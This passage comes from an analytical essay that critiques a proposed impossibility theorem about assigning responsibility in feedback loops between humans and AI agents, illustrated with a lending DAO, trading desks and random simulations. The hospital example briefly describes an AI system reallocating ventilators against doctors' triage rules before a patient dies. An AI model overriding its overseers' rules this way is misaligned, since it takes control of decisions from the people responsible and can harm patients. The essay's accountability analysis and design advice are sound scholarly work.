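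This contradiction does not depend on Non-vacuity, which matters only if the organization sets τ above 1/n. For example, if the DAO required someone to bear at least half the responsibility, the threshold for Marta's loop would fall from 0.667 to 0.5.

Suppose each of the DAO's two agents has an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8. Their product, 0.72, is above the threshold. Each of the three participants can bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 0.84, which leaves 0.16 unassigned. Foreseeability prevents assigning more to them, and attributability prevents assigning the rest to anyone else.

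The theorem counts the AI agents as bearers of responsibility. Marta's share is at most 0.28, and the other 0.56 belongs to two programs that can't pay compensation. A DAO that wants humans to answer for everything would therefore have a problem well below the threshold, unless the agents' owners took over the agents' shares.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also say that transparency and audits can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But they count better information as a reduction in autonomy, so these measures can still help. If shared logs let participants predict the agents better and cut epistemic autonomy from 0.8 to 0.7, the product would fall to 0.63 and the assignable total would rise to 1.11, with no change in the agents' powers.

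The formula has the odd implication that adding agents to a loop can eliminate leftover responsibility. A third agent as opaque as the other two would raise the assignable total to 4 × 0.28 = 1.12, leaving nothing unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga therefore advise designers to avoid small loops, but a larger loop makes the problem of many hands worse.

### One-way advice

The theorem doesn't apply without a mixed loop, however autonomous the agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of 20 elected officials and staff who use four AI systems to draft policies, summarize public comments, analyze regulations and handle letters. The officials review everything before acting, and their reactions don't go back to the AI systems during the same decision.

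Marta's work would fit this pattern if an agent recommended a rate, she accepted or rejected it, and the matter ended there. If the agent read her rejection and immediately tried a different rate, the two would form a loop.

Whether influence forms a loop can depend on the period under study. An agent that learns from Marta's decisions over six months is in a loop with her, even if each rate change looks one-way. The model holds the pattern of influence fixed within a chosen period, so an analyst may find no loop in a single decision but several over a whole year.

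Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that one-way arrangements are "always governable" is too strong, because reviewers can be overloaded. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives the example of a clinician who remains formally responsible while a growing caseload makes that responsibility harder to exercise.

### Trading desks, hospitals and 3,000 random systems

The worked example closest to a DAO's business is a trading operation with ten humans (traders and compliance officers) and eight AI agents. The lowest compound autonomy is 0.621 and the smallest mixed loop has three participants, so the assignable total is 3 × (1 − 0.621), or 1.137, and the system passes. Tibebu and Shemtaga then raise both kinds of autonomy for every agent by moving each value part of the way to 1.

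| Part of the distance closed | Lowest compound autonomy | Assignable total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.621 | 1.137 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.656 | 1.032 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 40% | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.352 |

The last two autonomy figures are slightly too high. Under the stated rule, they could be at most 0.697 and 0.773, which are still above the threshold of 0.667.

All these autonomy figures are assumptions, and small errors in measuring them would matter. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate that an error of up to 0.05 in each kind of autonomy can shift the product by up to 0.1. The original trading system is only 0.046 below the threshold, so a firm that measured those values couldn't tell whether the system was above or below it.

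In the paper's opening example, a hospital system reallocates ventilators against the doctors' triage rules and a patient dies. Existing frameworks don't satisfactorily settle who is accountable. But the paper's simplified model of the case passes easily. The lowest compound autonomy in the mixed loop is 0.175, and the assignable total is 2.475. The agent that allocates resources isn't in a loop with any human.

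They also generated 3,000 random systems, each with five humans and five agents. Each possible link between two participants had a 30% chance of existing in 1,000 of the systems, and a 50% or 70% chance in the others. Every system below its threshold had no leftover responsibility, and every system with a mixed loop above its threshold had some. This result was nearly guaranteed because the program calculated the leftover as 1 − n × (1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ is above 1 − 1/n.

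Tibebu and Shemtaga say that these experiments check the model's internal consistency and don't show that it describes real organizations. In another run, they gave the agents high autonomy, averaging about 0.83 on each scale. Even in the model, most of these systems didn't cross the threshold. Only 6.9% crossed it when τ was 0.01, and 27.2% did when someone had to bear at least half the responsibility.

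### A conflict that needs no AI

Two of the axioms conflict even in everyday cases. Suppose a driver glances at her phone, knowing she has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone, and she does. Nobody else contributed. The foreseeability bound limits her responsibility to 0.001, but completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. This leaves 0.999 of the responsibility unassigned, even though the case involves no AI and no loop.

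Most people would hold the driver fully responsible. They would ask whether she should have recognized the risk and whether it was reasonable to take it, but they wouldn't multiply her responsibility by the probability of harm. Foreseeability is usually a condition for blame and doesn't limit how much blame someone deserves.

The same problem undermines the claim that responsibility can always be assigned below the threshold. To prove it, Tibebu and Shemtaga divide responsibility in proportion to each participant's foresight. This keeps each share within the foreseeability bound only if the probabilities of harm that the participants foresaw add up to at least 1. They justify that assumption with a legal test under which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. But whether something caused the harm doesn't determine how probable the harm looked beforehand.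 If three hospital participants each saw a 1% chance of a death, they could together bear only 3% of the responsibility (0.03), not the 2.475 that the formula appears to allow.

The law often rejects the foreseeability bound too. Strict liability can make a blasting company pay for an accident it thought very unlikely, and vicarious liability can make an employer pay for an employee's careless driving even if the employer didn't predict the crash. Tibebu and Shemtaga could reply that these rules settle who pays, not who deserves blame. But their case for completeness also relies on liability law, under which someone can be made to pay for so many harms partly because foreseeability doesn't cap liability.

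Completeness, which requires shares of responsibility to add up to 1, also has problems. Suppose a payment needs two treasurers' signatures, and both knowingly sign a fraudulent one. Either could have stopped it. Adding a third corrupt signer wouldn't make the first two less guilty, but their shares would fall from a half each to a third. Joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga cite in support of full allocation, can make each wrongdoer liable to the victim for the entire loss, so the liabilities add up to more than 1, even though the victim can collect only once.

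The paper also cites Bovens, but the kind of forum he described can question Marta and both agents' owners about the same low reserve without first assigning each of them a fraction of the blame.

### Gaps in ordinary voting

Other formal work found responsibility gaps among people alone. It used a different test, under which someone is responsible for an outcome if they could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) discuss US states where a condemned prisoner can be spared only if both a board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse and an innocent prisoner is executed, nobody is responsible under this test, because neither the board nor the governor could have saved him alone.

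In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) proved that when participants know all earlier moves, a yes-or-no procedure avoids responsibility gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, every path to a decision includes a point where one participant alone can secure either result. An ordinary DAO vote does not meet this condition unless one holder has a majority of the votes.

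The test also allows several people to be responsible at once, without dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among them. Suppose the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count both as responsible for the bill's failure, because either could have made it law.

Braham and van Hees found in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of situations, procedures without a dictator can avoid gaps in responsibility only by making different people responsible for different features of the outcome. A DAO could often accept this. One person might answer for the borrowing rate and another for the reserve, as long as somebody also answers for how the two interact.

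These results make it harder to blame AI for every responsibility gap, because some gaps come from how a group makes decisions and others from the definition of responsibility.

### Information and probability

The lemma about foresight has a more basic flaw. Its proof starts with a limit on how much a participant's information can reduce uncertainty about the outcome, and turns this into a limit on the probability the participant can assign to the outcome. But knowing little about an event doesn't make it improbable. In a town where it rains on 90% of days, someone in a windowless room with no forecast can assign rain a 90% probability.

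Tibebu and Shemtaga's own appendix includes a bound that allows for this, as part of the proof of a related result:

κ ≤ P + √(CI ÷ 2)

*P* is the outcome's base rate, its probability before anyone looks at the particular case, and *CI* measures what the participant's information adds. If *P* is 0.9 and the information adds nothing, the bound is 0.9. The lemma omits the base rate and includes only a limit based on autonomy.

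If the lending DAO's reserve had fallen below the minimum in nine of the last ten months, Marta could predict another low month with about 90% probability, however opaque the agents were. But the lemma would cap her foresight at 0.28. If all three participants could make the same prediction from the record, the foreseeability bound would allow shares of up to 2.7 in total, so no responsibility would have to go unassigned.

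The lemma can't be right in general. The reserve will either fall below the minimum or stay above it, so Marta's probabilities for the two results must add up to 1. But only the loop's participants affect which one happens, so the lemma applies to both results and caps each probability at 0.28, for a total of at most 0.56. The same contradiction arises whenever compound autonomy is above 0.5. The theorem's threshold is never lower than that, so the lemma fails in exactly the systems where the theorem relies on it.

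The proof also needs an outcome that nobody outside the loop can influence. The appendix argues that every mixed loop produces one because outsiders can't change the rules by which its participants respond, but outsiders can still change the inputs to those rules. For example, the lending DAO's voters set the range of permitted rates, which affects the reserve, so under attributability they could bear some of the missing 0.16.

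The axioms still conflict, inside or outside a loop, when a harm is rare enough. Opaque agents may worsen the conflict by making a harm harder to foresee. But the proof doesn't establish that responsibility becomes impossible to assign at 1 − 1/n, and a DAO shouldn't use that number as a safety limit.

### Partial, collective and relational responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga anticipated objections to the axioms, including that an organization might accept partial responsibility. If only a fraction γ of responsibility has to find an owner, the threshold becomes 1 − γ/n. With γ at 0.8, the threshold for Marta's loop rises from 0.667 to about 0.733, so her agents' 0.72 is now below it. They reply that this raises the limit without removing it, and that the unassigned fraction is a failure of governance. They also concede that choosing γ is a moral decision rather than a mathematical one.

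Another objection is that participants can pool their knowledge. Marta may know which loans are weak, while the agents know how they will respond to a change in rates. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that the impossibility would still hold at a higher threshold, because the effects of interaction don't belong to any one participant. Their appendix gives no formula for that threshold. They also confuse causing an effect with foreseeing it, since a group might accurately predict what its members will cause together.

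They are more hopeful about assigning responsibility to coalitions, such as Marta and both agents as a unit. This might restore full allocation, but they leave the details to a later paper. One method they mention is the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds across all the groups that participant could join. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) shows that this is the only method whose shares add up to the total, are equal for equal contributors and never fall when a contribution grows. But the Shapley value violates other conditions, including one on how blame should respond to an agent's performance. A victim also can't tell from a coalition's share whom to contact.

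The relational reply departs furthest from individual responsibility. Some traditions, including Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, treat responsibility as belonging to a group and its relationships. Tibebu and Shemtaga agree that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

### Designing around feedback

The theorem's practical advice is better than its proof. An agent's autonomy is only part of the risk, because two agents with modest autonomy can produce surprising results when each keeps reacting to the other and to a person. Before approving several agents, a DAO can list what each one reads and who reads its output, then follow those connections to find feedback loops.

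Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing agents from adapting to a reviewer's response within the same decision period. Marta's DAO could hold the first agent's instructions fixed for a week after each change, so she could see how the reserve responded before stepping in again. In an emergency, she would need a way to break the loop, such as freezing both agents' settings.

The whole loop also needs testing, even if each agent has passed its own test. The theorem assumes that feedback eventually settles into a single stable pattern, so it doesn't cover two trading agents that keep outbidding each other. Such a loop could do far more damage than one that settles. A simulation that starts both agents with a sudden price change could reveal the problem before they handle real money.

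Responsibility also depends on the order of decisions. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman and two men that must send a woman and a man in matching colors. If all three choose their costumes independently and every color is different, none of them alone could have guaranteed a match. If the woman chooses after seeing both men's costumes, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure.

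Marta could have the same role if both agents submitted their plans to her and nothing took effect until she approved the combination. The DAO would know whom to question about a low reserve, but she would have sole power over the decision, and the agents could act no faster than she could read their plans. For routine changes, the DAO could let the agents act within tight limits and make Marta answerable for running the loop, including for any harms she thought unlikely. She would have to accept that duty in advance, as Ines did, and be able to switch the loop off.
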